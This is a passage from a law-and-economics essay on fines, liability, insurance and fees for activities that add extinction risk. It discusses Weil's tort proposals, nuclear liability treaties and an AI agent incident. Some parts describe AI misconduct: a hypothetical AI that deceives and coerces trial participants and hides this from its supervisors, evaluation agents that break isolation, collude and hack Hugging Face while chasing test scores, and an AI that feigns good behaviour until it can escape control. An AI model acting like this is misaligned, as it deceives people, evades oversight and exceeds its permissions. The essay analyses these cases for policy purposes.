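Suppose a laboratory director thinks there is a 10% chance that her planned experiment would add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A $10 million test would settle whether it does. If the law punishes only people who know about a danger, she can avoid the cost of the test, and the chance that its result forces her to cancel the experiment, by not testing. If the law instead fines her for the added risk regardless of what she knew, running the experiment untested carries an expected fine of up to $8 billion, so the test is well worth its price.

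Chemical manufacturers have long had reasons not to test their products. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) explains that American courts required people with cancer to produce research showing that a particular product had caused it. Few could, and government programmes were unlikely to do the research for them. A manufacturer could therefore generally avoid liability by doing no research, whereas testing might produce evidence against it. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market at the time, though she blames this on market and regulatory failures as well as the courts. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) adds that environmental laws did not require companies to assess the harm they might do, and imposed more regulation on those that did.

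Forcing companies to publish their test results does not solve the problem. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. A firm that is allowed to keep its results private loses little from a bad one, because customers cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or has never tested. If it must publish, a bad result reduces its sales, so it has less reason to test. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the costs.

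In their model, the disclosure rule does not matter when firms must pay for all the harm they cause, with or without fault, because customers who know they will be compensated do not need the information. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, so the public would still need the results. But a charge owed regardless of fault would at least remove the company's reward for ignorance.

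The most direct remedy is a duty to test. *Deciphering the chemical soup* (Lin 2010) proposes using public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares, to compel the testing of chemicals. Some products already have to be tested, but regulators can miss important risks when they decide which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to check whether the smoke was poisonous.

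Wagner distinguishes uncertainty that a company could have removed by reasonable research from uncertainty that no available experiment can remove. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would take three million exposed animals and another three million for comparison. A laboratory can't run an equivalent trial for extinction, but it can test how often its filters fail and how easily its virus spreads. A duty to test should focus on parts of the danger like these.

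A regulator could also assume a high risk for untested work. If the assumed risk were one in 100,000, a laboratory that had not tested its work would owe $800 billion, while one with good evidence that its risk was one in ten million would owe $8 billion. This would give laboratories a strong reason to test, but also a reason to run many tests and submit only the favourable results. They should therefore have to register each test before starting it, as drug companies do with clinical trials.

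Companies may still avoid testing if an honest result can ruin them. Wagner criticises American courts for offering no reliable immunity to manufacturers with exemplary testing programmes. A safe harbour, a rule that protects people who have taken specified steps, would provide that immunity. But complete protection would encourage too much of the protected activity. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of drivers who meet every emissions standard and so ignore the pollution from each extra mile. Similarly, a laboratory that paid nothing after passing its tests would have no reason to limit its experiments, even though each one added a little risk. The safe harbour should therefore protect the laboratory's staff from punishment but still make the laboratory pay for the remaining risk.

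### Hidden accidents and protected reports

If a technician catches an engineered virus because of faulty equipment and recovers without infecting anyone else, her laboratory may be the only organisation that knows. The laboratory risks a fine if it reports the accident and will probably avoid one if it doesn't. If it stays silent, other laboratories with the same faulty equipment won't be warned.

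A lower fine for people who report themselves can change this. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the ordinary fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, so an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay $100. If the fine for a self-reported offence is $99, she does better by reporting, and the law deters offences almost as well as before. The authorities spend less on finding offenders and can contain a leak sooner.

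The discount has to be much larger when companies cannot pay the full fine. Suppose a laboratory has $20 billion in assets and a 10% chance of being caught for an offence that calls for an $80 billion fine. It can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss from staying silent is $2 billion. It will report only if the fine for doing so is below $2 billion, a small fraction of the full fine. A company may also stop looking for violations by its own staff if it becomes liable for whatever it finds. Polinsky and Shavell credit the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen with identifying this problem.

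Aviation has the best-known system of protected reporting. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood their approach instructions and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US Federal Aviation Administration then started a national reporting scheme. It soon handed the scheme to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

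NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the regulator learns of her mistake in some other way, though the regulator can still record that she broke the rules. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or anyone who has committed another violation in the previous five years.

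Separating the agency that collects reports from the one that punishes would suit a treaty on existential risk. Other features of the aviation system would work badly there. Aviation produces thousands of similar incidents, so NASA can disguise their origin, whereas a report about an unusual virus might identify the only laboratory that has it. Ten days is also too long to wait for a report if the virus is contagious. A treaty could require an immediate report to a health agency and forbid prosecutors to use the report, but let them prove the offence from other evidence.

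Protection for self-reporting is hard to extend to grave dangers, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy illustrates. The agency waives most penalties if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. But the policy excludes violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, which are the ones that those enforcing a treaty on existential risk would most need to know about. A better exclusion would depend on the offender's conduct. Someone who knowingly took a forbidden risk should not escape punishment by reporting it afterwards, but a laboratory whose filter failed unexpectedly should be protected if it reports the failure, however serious the result might have been.

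### Leaving offenders a reason to stop

Suppose the authorities are certain to catch the company with $20 billion in assets. The fine reaches $20 billion at an added risk of one in four million. Past that point the company loses everything whether it creates a one-in-a-million risk or a one-in-100 risk, so the fine gives it no further reason to hold back. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of kidnappers who face the same sentence whether or not they kill their victim, so the law gives them no additional reason to spare her. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the effect of punishing worse offences more severely than lesser ones.

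California's three-strikes law provides some evidence of how people respond to severe penalties. Under the law, people with two serious or violent convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third felony, even a fairly minor one. In a 2008 study, the economist Radha Iyengar estimated that the law reduced offending by 28% among people at risk of a third strike. But when they did offend, they were more likely to commit a violent crime. This evidence is about individuals, and a company with lawyers may respond to penalties more or less strongly.

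One remedy is to set lower fines for lesser offences, which leaves room for higher fines for worse ones. More people will then commit the lesser offences, but Polinsky and Shavell show that this can still be worthwhile if some of them would otherwise have done something worse. Inspectors could also concentrate on the most dangerous projects, which raises the expected penalty for those projects without raising the fine. A treaty could reserve prison for the gravest conduct, and let a company recover part of its fine by closing the project and surrendering the dangerous material.

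Extinction Bounties proposes a daily fine, which gives offenders a continuing reason to stop. A fine of $1 million a day on each of 200 researchers would come to $73 billion a year. But the fine would be the same however dangerous the work was, so a team that had decided to continue would have no financial reason to choose a safer version.

### Gaming the estimate

A company that persuades a regulator to accept a risk estimate of one in ten million instead of one in a million cuts its fine from $80 billion to $8 billion. It can therefore afford to spend heavily on experts who will defend the lower estimate.

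Banks have had a similar incentive to understate risk. Regulators make them fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and international rules have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much they need. A lower estimate of risk means a lower requirement. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks and found that these models systematically underestimated default rates. The banks charged higher interest on the loans concerned, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator. The economists could check the estimates because some borrowers default every year, whereas an understated risk of extinction might never be detected.

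A regulator can reduce gaming by choosing the assessors itself and paying them from a common fund. It could also give more weight to experts who have accurately forecast events that do happen, such as filter failures and staff infections. A sudden fall in a company's estimated risk just before a fine is due should prompt an inspection.

Another solution is to publish a list of charges instead of estimating each project's risk separately. A laboratory might owe a fixed amount for working with a certain class of virus, less a deduction for each safeguard. Companies could then argue about the list only when the regulator revised it, not every time they owed money. But they would concentrate on the safeguards that reduced their charges. Polinsky and Shavell describe a factory that has to install a scrubber, a device that cleans its smoke. Inspectors can easily see the scrubber but not how well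 the factory maintains it, so the factory has too little reason to clean it. A list of charges would need surprise inspections and tests of working equipment, and it would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to include.

### Work that lowers another risk

A vaccine laboratory may add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction through a leak and reduce the risk from natural or deliberate epidemics by three in a million. A regulator that counts only the added risk would charge it $80 billion, although the laboratory has made humanity safer. If the charge closes the laboratory, the law will have increased the total risk.

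Regulators already face smaller versions of this problem. In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration declined to make parents buy a separate seat for every infant on a flight. The seats would have protected babies on board, but some families would have driven to avoid the cost, and driving is more dangerous than flying.

The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses short invented stories to illustrate other ways of reaching the same result. In one, a safety researcher at an AI company suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work only on a minor face-recognition fault, because an outdated law requires a fix before release. In another, the United States bans most AI research and the work moves to countries that care less about safety. The post presents these as patterns, not predictions, and invented stories cannot show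 how often such things happen. Iyengar did find that California's three-strikes law displaced some crime into neighbouring states.

Charging only for the net change in risk would be fairer to the vaccine laboratory. But developers of dangerous technologies would then claim that their work prevented something worse, and the benefits of research are often harder to estimate than the dangers. The regulator should demand the same quality of evidence for a reduction in risk as for an increase. A separate payment could reward proven reductions.

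It would often be easier to compare the laboratory with a safer way of doing the same work. If affordable containment would cut the risk of a leak from one in a million to one in ten million without affecting the vaccine, the regulator could charge for the avoidable 90% of the risk, or $72 billion. The laboratory would not owe this charge if it installed the containment, and the regulator would not have to estimate how many epidemics the vaccine might prevent.

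### Hindsight and luck

Many cases under such a law would probably arise from near misses, which are incidents that cause limited harm but show that much greater harm was possible. Hindsight makes it hard to judge fairly how careful somebody was before such an incident. In a 1995 experiment by the legal psychologists Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people considered whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Instructions designed to counteract hindsight bias made no significant difference.

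A judge should not ignore the accident, because it is evidence about the danger. Suppose a laboratory's filters are probably good, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a year, but there is a 10% chance that they come from a bad batch, with a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a year. After a failure, the chance that they were bad rises to about 92%. The judge can use the 92% figure when she decides how dangerous the laboratory was. When she decides whether the director was reckless, she has to use the 10% that the director could have known about.

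Hindsight can weaken deterrence as well as cause injustice. Polinsky and Shavell point out that convicting innocent people narrows the gap between what careful and careless people expect to pay. Suppose inspectors examine half of all laboratories, and courts acquit 20% of the careless ones inspected and convict 10% of the careful ones. Keeping the gap at $80 billion would then require a fine of about $229 billion, compared with $160 billion if courts made no errors. When courts may misjudge how careful someone was, people may also take wasteful precautions to avoid being wrongly convicted.

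Since Kamin and Rachlinski's instructions did not work, a treaty would do better to withhold the outcome from the people who judge the conduct. One panel could review the laboratory's dated safety records without knowing whether anything had escaped, and another could decide how much harm followed. Hiding the outcome would be difficult after a famous accident. Requiring a written safety assessment before the experiment would help in every case, because it would record what the staff believed at the time.

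A harmless outcome can mislead people. Space shuttles returned from several flights with damaged seals, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable before a seal failure destroyed *Challenger*.

A penalty for risk treats lucky and unlucky laboratories alike, which seems fair because a reckless director acts no worse when her luck is bad. Most legal systems nevertheless punish a drunk driver who kills someone more severely than one who gets home safely. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that this practice might amount to a lottery in which both drivers run the same risk of a heavy sentence. Such a lottery cannot work for extinction, because no court would be left to impose the heavy sentence.

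A director whose virus escapes and kills a thousand people owes compensation to the victims' families, which a luckier director does not. A treaty could charge both laboratories the same amount for the risk and make the unlucky one compensate its victims as well. The court should then deduct from what that laboratory owes the part of the risk charge that already covered the deaths it can count. Otherwise the laboratory would pay twice for the same danger, like a tank owner who owed $1 million for using the tank and another $10 million if it burst.

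The formula adds another element of luck, because offenders who are caught also pay for those who escape. A laboratory in a country where inspectors catch every offender owes $80 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, while an identical laboratory in a country where they catch half owes $160 billion. Better inspection everywhere would reduce this unfairness and also deter companies that could never pay the larger fine.

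## Collecting from companies before a catastrophe

A regulator that charges a company $80 billion for adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction can only collect the money before the catastrophe. The most detailed proposals for doing so come from people who study AI. They suggest lawsuits over smaller accidents, compulsory insurance or a fee paid in advance. Several of the proposals draw on the special liability rules that governments have had for nuclear power since the 1950s.

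### The judgment-proof problem

A judgment-proof company spends too little on safety. Suppose an AI company with $10 billion in assets could pay $200 million for a safeguard that removed a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, but the company would not buy it, because its own expected loss is only $100 million. It also has little reason to buy more than $10 billion of insurance, because the extra cover would benefit only the victims. Some companies make the problem worse by placing dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

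The usual alternative to liability is safety regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between them:

- **Knowledge:** liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about the danger and how to reduce it.
- **Ability to pay:** regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might do.
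- **Chance of a lawsuit:** regulation works better when the people harmed may never sue, for example because they cannot tell who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost:** liability is usually cheaper, because courts deal only with accidents, while inspectors have to check everyone.

After extinction, no company could pay for the harm and nobody would be left to sue, so those two considerations strongly favour regulation. Knowledge favours liability, at least for AI, because a few companies hold much of the expertise. In a companion paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell concluded that using both is generally best, since regulators lack information and companies may escape paying.

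### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability, punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance. He wants to keep the advantage of liability while getting around companies' inability to pay.

Strict liability is needed because negligence is hard to prove against an AI company. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed to make the trip or use such a heavy car. Similarly, a court would not ask whether a company should have built a dangerous AI system at all. The claimant would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make very advanced systems reliably safe. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes treating the development of such systems as an abnormally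 dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which courts already impose strict liability.

Punitive damages would make companies pay for the risk of catastrophes for which no court could collect afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Since this would be a windfall, Weil suggests paying part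 of such awards into an AI safety fund.

The third element is an insurance requirement that increases with the system's dangerous capabilities. Before releasing the system, a company would have to persuade an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital. Weil would also require insurance for training. The requirement would restrain managers who underestimate the danger or think they will never face a near-miss lawsuit.

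A court would need a boundary between harm that a company can pay for and harm that it cannot. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that his paper had put the boundary at $1 trillion, but actual insurance policies seemed to stop at about $10 billion. He would set the boundary low at first and let a company raise it by proving that it could insure more. If a company bought $100 billion of cover, only risks of harm above that amount would count towards punitive damages.

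Weil would also have to change how courts value a death. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lost and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can sue for the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would make the damages for a quick and painless extinction zero. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would reach that result.

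### Calculating a near-miss award

When several people sue, the court has to decide how much of the punitive damages each case should bear. Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the claimant's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is all the compensable loss expected from the system. EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved the injuries also halved that risk, EP would be 1. If the same precautions cut the risk by only 10%, EP would be 0.2. EA is the average value of EP for all the injuries.

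Suppose that half of the $10 million loss in the clinical trial came from deception and half from ordinary dosing errors. Preventing deception would do much more to prevent a catastrophe than preventing dosing errors, so a jury might set EP at 0.9 for the deceived participants and 0.1 for those harmed by dosing errors, which makes EA 0.5. The deceived participants would receive $1.8 billion of the $2 billion, and the others would receive $200 million. The company would save more by preventing deception than by preventing dosing errors.

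The formula uses the compensable loss that the company should have expected, but Weil suggests that a court could estimate it from the actual loss. These figures can be very different. If an incident like the clinical trial had a 10% chance of happening, a $2 billion award would have an expected cost of $200 million. To make the company take the whole $2 billion risk into account, the court would have to award $20 billion.

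The same adjustment produces enormous awards for existential risk. Suppose a company's work creates $80 billion a year of expected harm that nobody could compensate, and that one compensable incident is likely every ten years. The award for each incident has to cover ten years of this expected harm, so it is $800 billion. That is more than the total assets of Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, which reported about $619 billion in June 2025. A company with $20 billion in assets and a $10 billion insurance policy could pay at most $30 billion per incident, which averages $3 billion a year, less than 4% of the expected harm.

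Weil acknowledges a limit of this kind. He writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With policies of $10 billion, that would be $10 trillion, enough for a disaster that killed a million people if each life is valued at $10 million. Covering extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would take eight million near misses for every catastrophe, or 80,000 even if companies could insure $1 trillion. A smaller award could still deter a company if, like a fine based on gain, it exceeded the company's expected profit.

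### Punitive damages in American courts

A court normally awards punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which a claimant would struggle to prove against most AI companies. The US Supreme Court has also held that excessive awards violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) it struck down an award 500 times the claimant's loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be acceptable. The award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the loss.

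*TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more encouraging. The Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had worked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that this reasoning concerned potential harm to the claimant, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Someone who sues over a near miss would be one of eight billion people in danger, so the potential harm to her would be $10 of an $80 billion risk.

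Weil thinks American courts are unlikely to change the rules themselves, and he would prefer legislation. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he argues that it would also give companies the fair warning that due process requires. That answers the objection about surprise but does not remove the limit on punishing harm to others. A legislature could avoid the rules on punitive damages by making the payment a charge owed to a regulator, though the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines. Another reason to use a charge in an international scheme is that courts in many countries do not award punitive damages.

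Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the awards would make companies safer even if they were legal. Juries would estimate the risk case by case and reach very different figures, so a company might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of the danger, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how a particular system failed. He thinks juries' mistakes do little damage unless their estimates are consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to the average award they expect.

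Weil's reply about averages does not hold if awards can bankrupt the company. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, the company owns $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $30 billion. The average award is correct, but the company can pay only $20 billion of the larger award, so it pays $15 billion on average.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a way to reduce the variation. Under his "foom liability", punitive damages increase by a fixed formula with each item an incident matches on a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone. Weil objects that many items do not have yes-or-no answers, and that nothing justifies weighting them equally. He would accept a fixed formula in a statute if somebody found one that followed the real danger closely enough.

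### Catastrophes without a near miss

The most serious limitation is that a catastrophe may come without warning. An AI system with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. If a company and its insurer are confident that no smaller accident will come first, the prospect of near-miss damages will not affect their decisions. Weil concedes this and says that other policies might then be necessary, such as requiring a regulator's approval before release.

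Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls this a reason to give a lot of weight to EP in his formula. A company would then pay less for accidents whose prevention does little to reduce that risk. This makes the formula better targeted, but a company that has no accidents still pays nothing, regardless of EP.

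Some contributions to the danger are also too indirect for a lawsuit to succeed. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's rushed system injures people. Weil thinks no court would hold Meta liable, even though publishing the model made the accident more likely.

There have been near misses with nuclear weapons, but the people responsible work for governments. The interviewer on AXRP imagined an air force accidentally dropping a nuclear bomb, with five of its six safeguards off, on a farmer's field. The farmer could try to sue for the danger as well as for his crops. Weil doubted that this would make the military more careful, because taxpayers would pay and governments usually have immunity from lawsuits. He was more positive about liability for private laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. If such a laboratory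 could not afford insurance at the level of safety it could achieve, he said, that would suggest its research was not worth doing.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents should have been isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

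A hypothetical lawsuit by Hugging Face, with invented sums and probabilities, illustrates how Weil's scheme might apply. The first difficulty is strict liability, because the rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm. An intrusion may cost a company a great deal without injuring anyone or damaging anything tangible, so a statute would have to extend the rule to damage to computer systems.

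The jury would then have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had seemed before the evaluation began, based on what OpenAI knew or should have known. The agents appeared to be seeking higher scores, which is a narrower aim than taking control of the world. But hundreds of them got around their isolation and cooperated in an attack, which suggests that the same failure could have been much worse if their aim had been more dangerous. EP would probably be high, since better isolation and monitoring would also make it harder for agents with other aims to escape.

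Suppose Hugging Face lost $50 million and the jury put the added chance of extinction at one in 100 million. Punitive damages would be $800 million, or 16 times the loss. At one in a million, the damages would be $80 billion, or 1,600 times the loss. Both figures apply if an incident of this kind was certain to happen. If it had seemed only 10% likely, they would rise to $8 billion and $800 billion.

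Hugging Face might also settle privately or decide not to sue, and then nobody would collect anything for the danger to everyone else. A regulator should therefore be able to bring the claim. The incident is also a reason to require insurance for testing, because the agents did the damage during an evaluation.

### What insurers can cover

Insurers have a financial interest in checking a company's safety and could refuse cover to one that took too many risks, so Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects them to act partly as regulators. But an insurer with a $10 billion policy loses the same amount whether an accident kills a thousand people or everyone. It therefore has a reason to demand precautions against extinction only if they also prevent smaller accidents, or if the policy covers near-miss damages. Some American states, including California and New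 York, do not allow insurance against punitive damages, and would have to change their laws to permit such cover.

Insurers may not want to cover existential risk either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses should happen by chance, insurers should be able to estimate how likely and how large they are, and the largest possible loss should have a limit. Extinction does not meet the last two conditions, and a deliberate attempt to cause it does not meet the first either.

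*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers already carry a lot of AI risk unintentionally, because their ordinary policies do not mention AI and they may have to pay for its mistakes without having charged for them. Some have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Past claims are a poor guide to setting premiums, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. Since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

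The report nevertheless predicts that businesses using AI agents could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on standards, testing and accident data. An AI insurance company led the work and would benefit from such a market, though its authors also include Weil and many independent researchers. Even $10 billion of cover would be only 1/80 of the $800 billion award in the example.

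For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest government support, a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier AI companies share the liability that one of them could not pay. But five companies with $20 billion each could contribute at most $100 billion in total, an eighth of the award.

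### Charging before the work starts

Trout's own alternative would charge developers without waiting for a near miss. Anyone who trained an AI model above a certain size would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts thought it was. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters too large for private insurance. Trout notes that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either, so for that part of the risk the fee is a tax on danger.

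The main problem is getting honest estimates, because the people who know most about a system usually work for its developer. Trout would survey independent experts and the developers every year, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If 30% of experts choose an estimate that the group expected only 15% to choose, that answer scores well. In theory, people then do best by reporting what they believe, provided they expect most others to be honest. The method suits existential risk because answers can be scored without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

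Developers would still have a reason to report low risks, because lower fees would save them far more than they could earn from the survey. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The developer would then have a reason to exaggerate its competitors' risks, so he wants most respondents to be independent, with large fines for collusion. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

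The fee for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would be the same $80 billion. A company that could not pay it could not start the run, whereas under Weil's punitive damages it could start and go bankrupt later. An advance fee is therefore much stronger against existential risk. But an exaggerated estimate of the risk would stop useful work, and there would be no accident to show that the estimate was wrong.

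### The nuclear liability treaties

Nuclear accidents can also cost more than a company owns. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a reactor liable without proof of fault and direct all claims to it, so victims do not have to find out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier made the mistake. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened. Under the current Paris rules, they have 30 years to claim for injuries and generally ten for damage to property.

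The Paris system, which a supplementary convention signed in Brussels extends, has three layers of money. Tran gives the minimum amounts. The United States has a similar arrangement under its Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for which Trout and colleagues give approximate figures:

| Layer | Paris and Brussels conventions | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First | €700 million from the operator's insurance | About $500 million from the operator's insurance |
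| Second | €500 million from the country where the reactor is | About $13 billion from all reactor operators together |
| Third | €300 million from the member countries together | The federal government |

The Vienna Convention lets each country set its own limit. A 1997 protocol requires at least 300 million special drawing rights (roughly $400 million), a unit used by the International Monetary Fund.

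Critics say caps subsidise dangerous activity, because the operator saves the cost of insuring against damage above the cap. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $188 billion, while the three Paris layers add up to €1.5 billion. Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He wants liability to prevent accidents, and adds that engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make very advanced AI safe.

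However, removing the cap does not ensure that the operator can pay. Japan never limited its operators' liability, and the government still had to finance the compensation for Fukushima. The cap hardly matters for extinction. A company that adds a one-in-a-million risk expects to lose $13,500 under a cap of $13.5 billion, and $20,000 with no cap if it owns $20 billion. Both amounts are trivial compared with $80 billion. A cap would weaken Weil's scheme more, because it would limit what courts could award after a near miss.

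The argument for capping liability is that insurers will not cover an unlimited loss, so a cap can produce more money for victims than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict, limited and exclusive liability for AI developers, but only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Trout also argues that governments cannot credibly promise to abandon victims after a disaster, so they may as well charge for the protection they already provide. But the price has to depend on safety. The United States used to charge nuclear operators for its indemnity according to each plant's maximum power, so the fee gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully.

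### Two proposals from 2026

Tran's January 2026 paper considers whether AI could have an international system of this kind. Besides the nuclear treaties, it draws on international schemes from the COVID-19 pandemic. These compensated people injured by vaccines, even in countries with weak courts, and did not require them to prove fault. Tran thinks a similar approach could help people harmed by AI, but questions whether governments should fund it. Vaccines protect the public, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. A state guarantee could make taxpayers cover the losses while the companies keep the profits. Tran sees a better case for public money where governments help to develop or use the AI system.

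An international minimum is also hard to set. Poorer countries may not be able to provide €500 million, but letting every country choose its own amount gives victims unequal protection. Coverage also depends on which countries join. Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna systems were separate, so an accident in a country belonging to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country belonging to the other. Some countries with reactors, such as China, joined neither. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make an agreement on AI even harder, and does not propose a particular institution.

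The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, offers a model bill that a single country or state could pass. The bill, published in July and summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The bill covers only general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause harm on this scale and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

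All the developers in the chain would be jointly liable and would divide the cost according to how much each had contributed. Companies that only use a model would be exempt, and a developer could not transfer its liability to them by contract. A developer that published its model for others to modify would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version.

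The bill deals with the difficulty of proving negligence, and its contract rules would stop developers from passing the cost to smaller companies. But the institute's summary includes neither compulsory insurance nor damages for near misses, so a developer would still owe nothing for a risk of extinction until people had died or suffered large losses. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not qualify unless a court decided that the company's systems were critical infrastructure. A legislature that wanted to cover such incidents could keep the bill's thresholds for compensation and add a lower one for near misses, which would let a regulator investigate the danger and charge the developer for it.

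## Rewarding those who reduce or report risk

A penalty for creating risk gives a laboratory a reason to make its own work safer, but not to reduce risks that others create. A law could also pay people for reducing risk, at the same rate it charges those who add to it. Rewarding people is harder than penalising them, though, because they can easily claim to have prevented something that was never going to happen.

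### Baselines and additionality

To pay for a reduction in risk, a regulator has to subtract the actual risk from the baseline, which is the risk that would have existed without the work to reduce it. Suppose a virologist announces an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, then cancels it and asks for $80 billion, the charge for a risk of that size. She has made the world safer if she had intended to go ahead, but if she hadn't, the regulator would be paying for a reduction that never happened. Either way, paying her would give other virologists a reason to propose dangerous experiments so that they could be paid to cancel them.

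A reduction in risk may fail the test that climate negotiators call additionality, which requires that the reduction would not have happened without payment. A laboratory that was going to replace its air filters next month anyway does reduce risk by replacing them, but paying for the new filters would buy no extra safety.

Fines need a baseline too, but a company will usually appeal if the regulator's error makes its fine too large, whereas it will keep quiet about an error that makes its reward too large. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) describes two ways in which participants exploit a bad baseline. One is moral hazard, in which they deliberately make matters worse while the regulator is measuring the baseline. The other is adverse selection, in which the scheme mostly attracts participants whose baselines are already too generous.

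A simple precaution is to pay no one for obeying the law. If the virologist's experiment was illegal, she should get no money for cancelling it.

### Charging above a benchmark and paying below it

Suppose a regulator gives every virus laboratory a benchmark extinction risk of one in a million per year. Laboratories above the benchmark pay $80 billion for each extra one-in-a-million of risk, and those below it receive money at the same rate. The table shows what three laboratories would pay or receive, and how the sums would change if the regulator set the benchmark 0.1 in a million too high.

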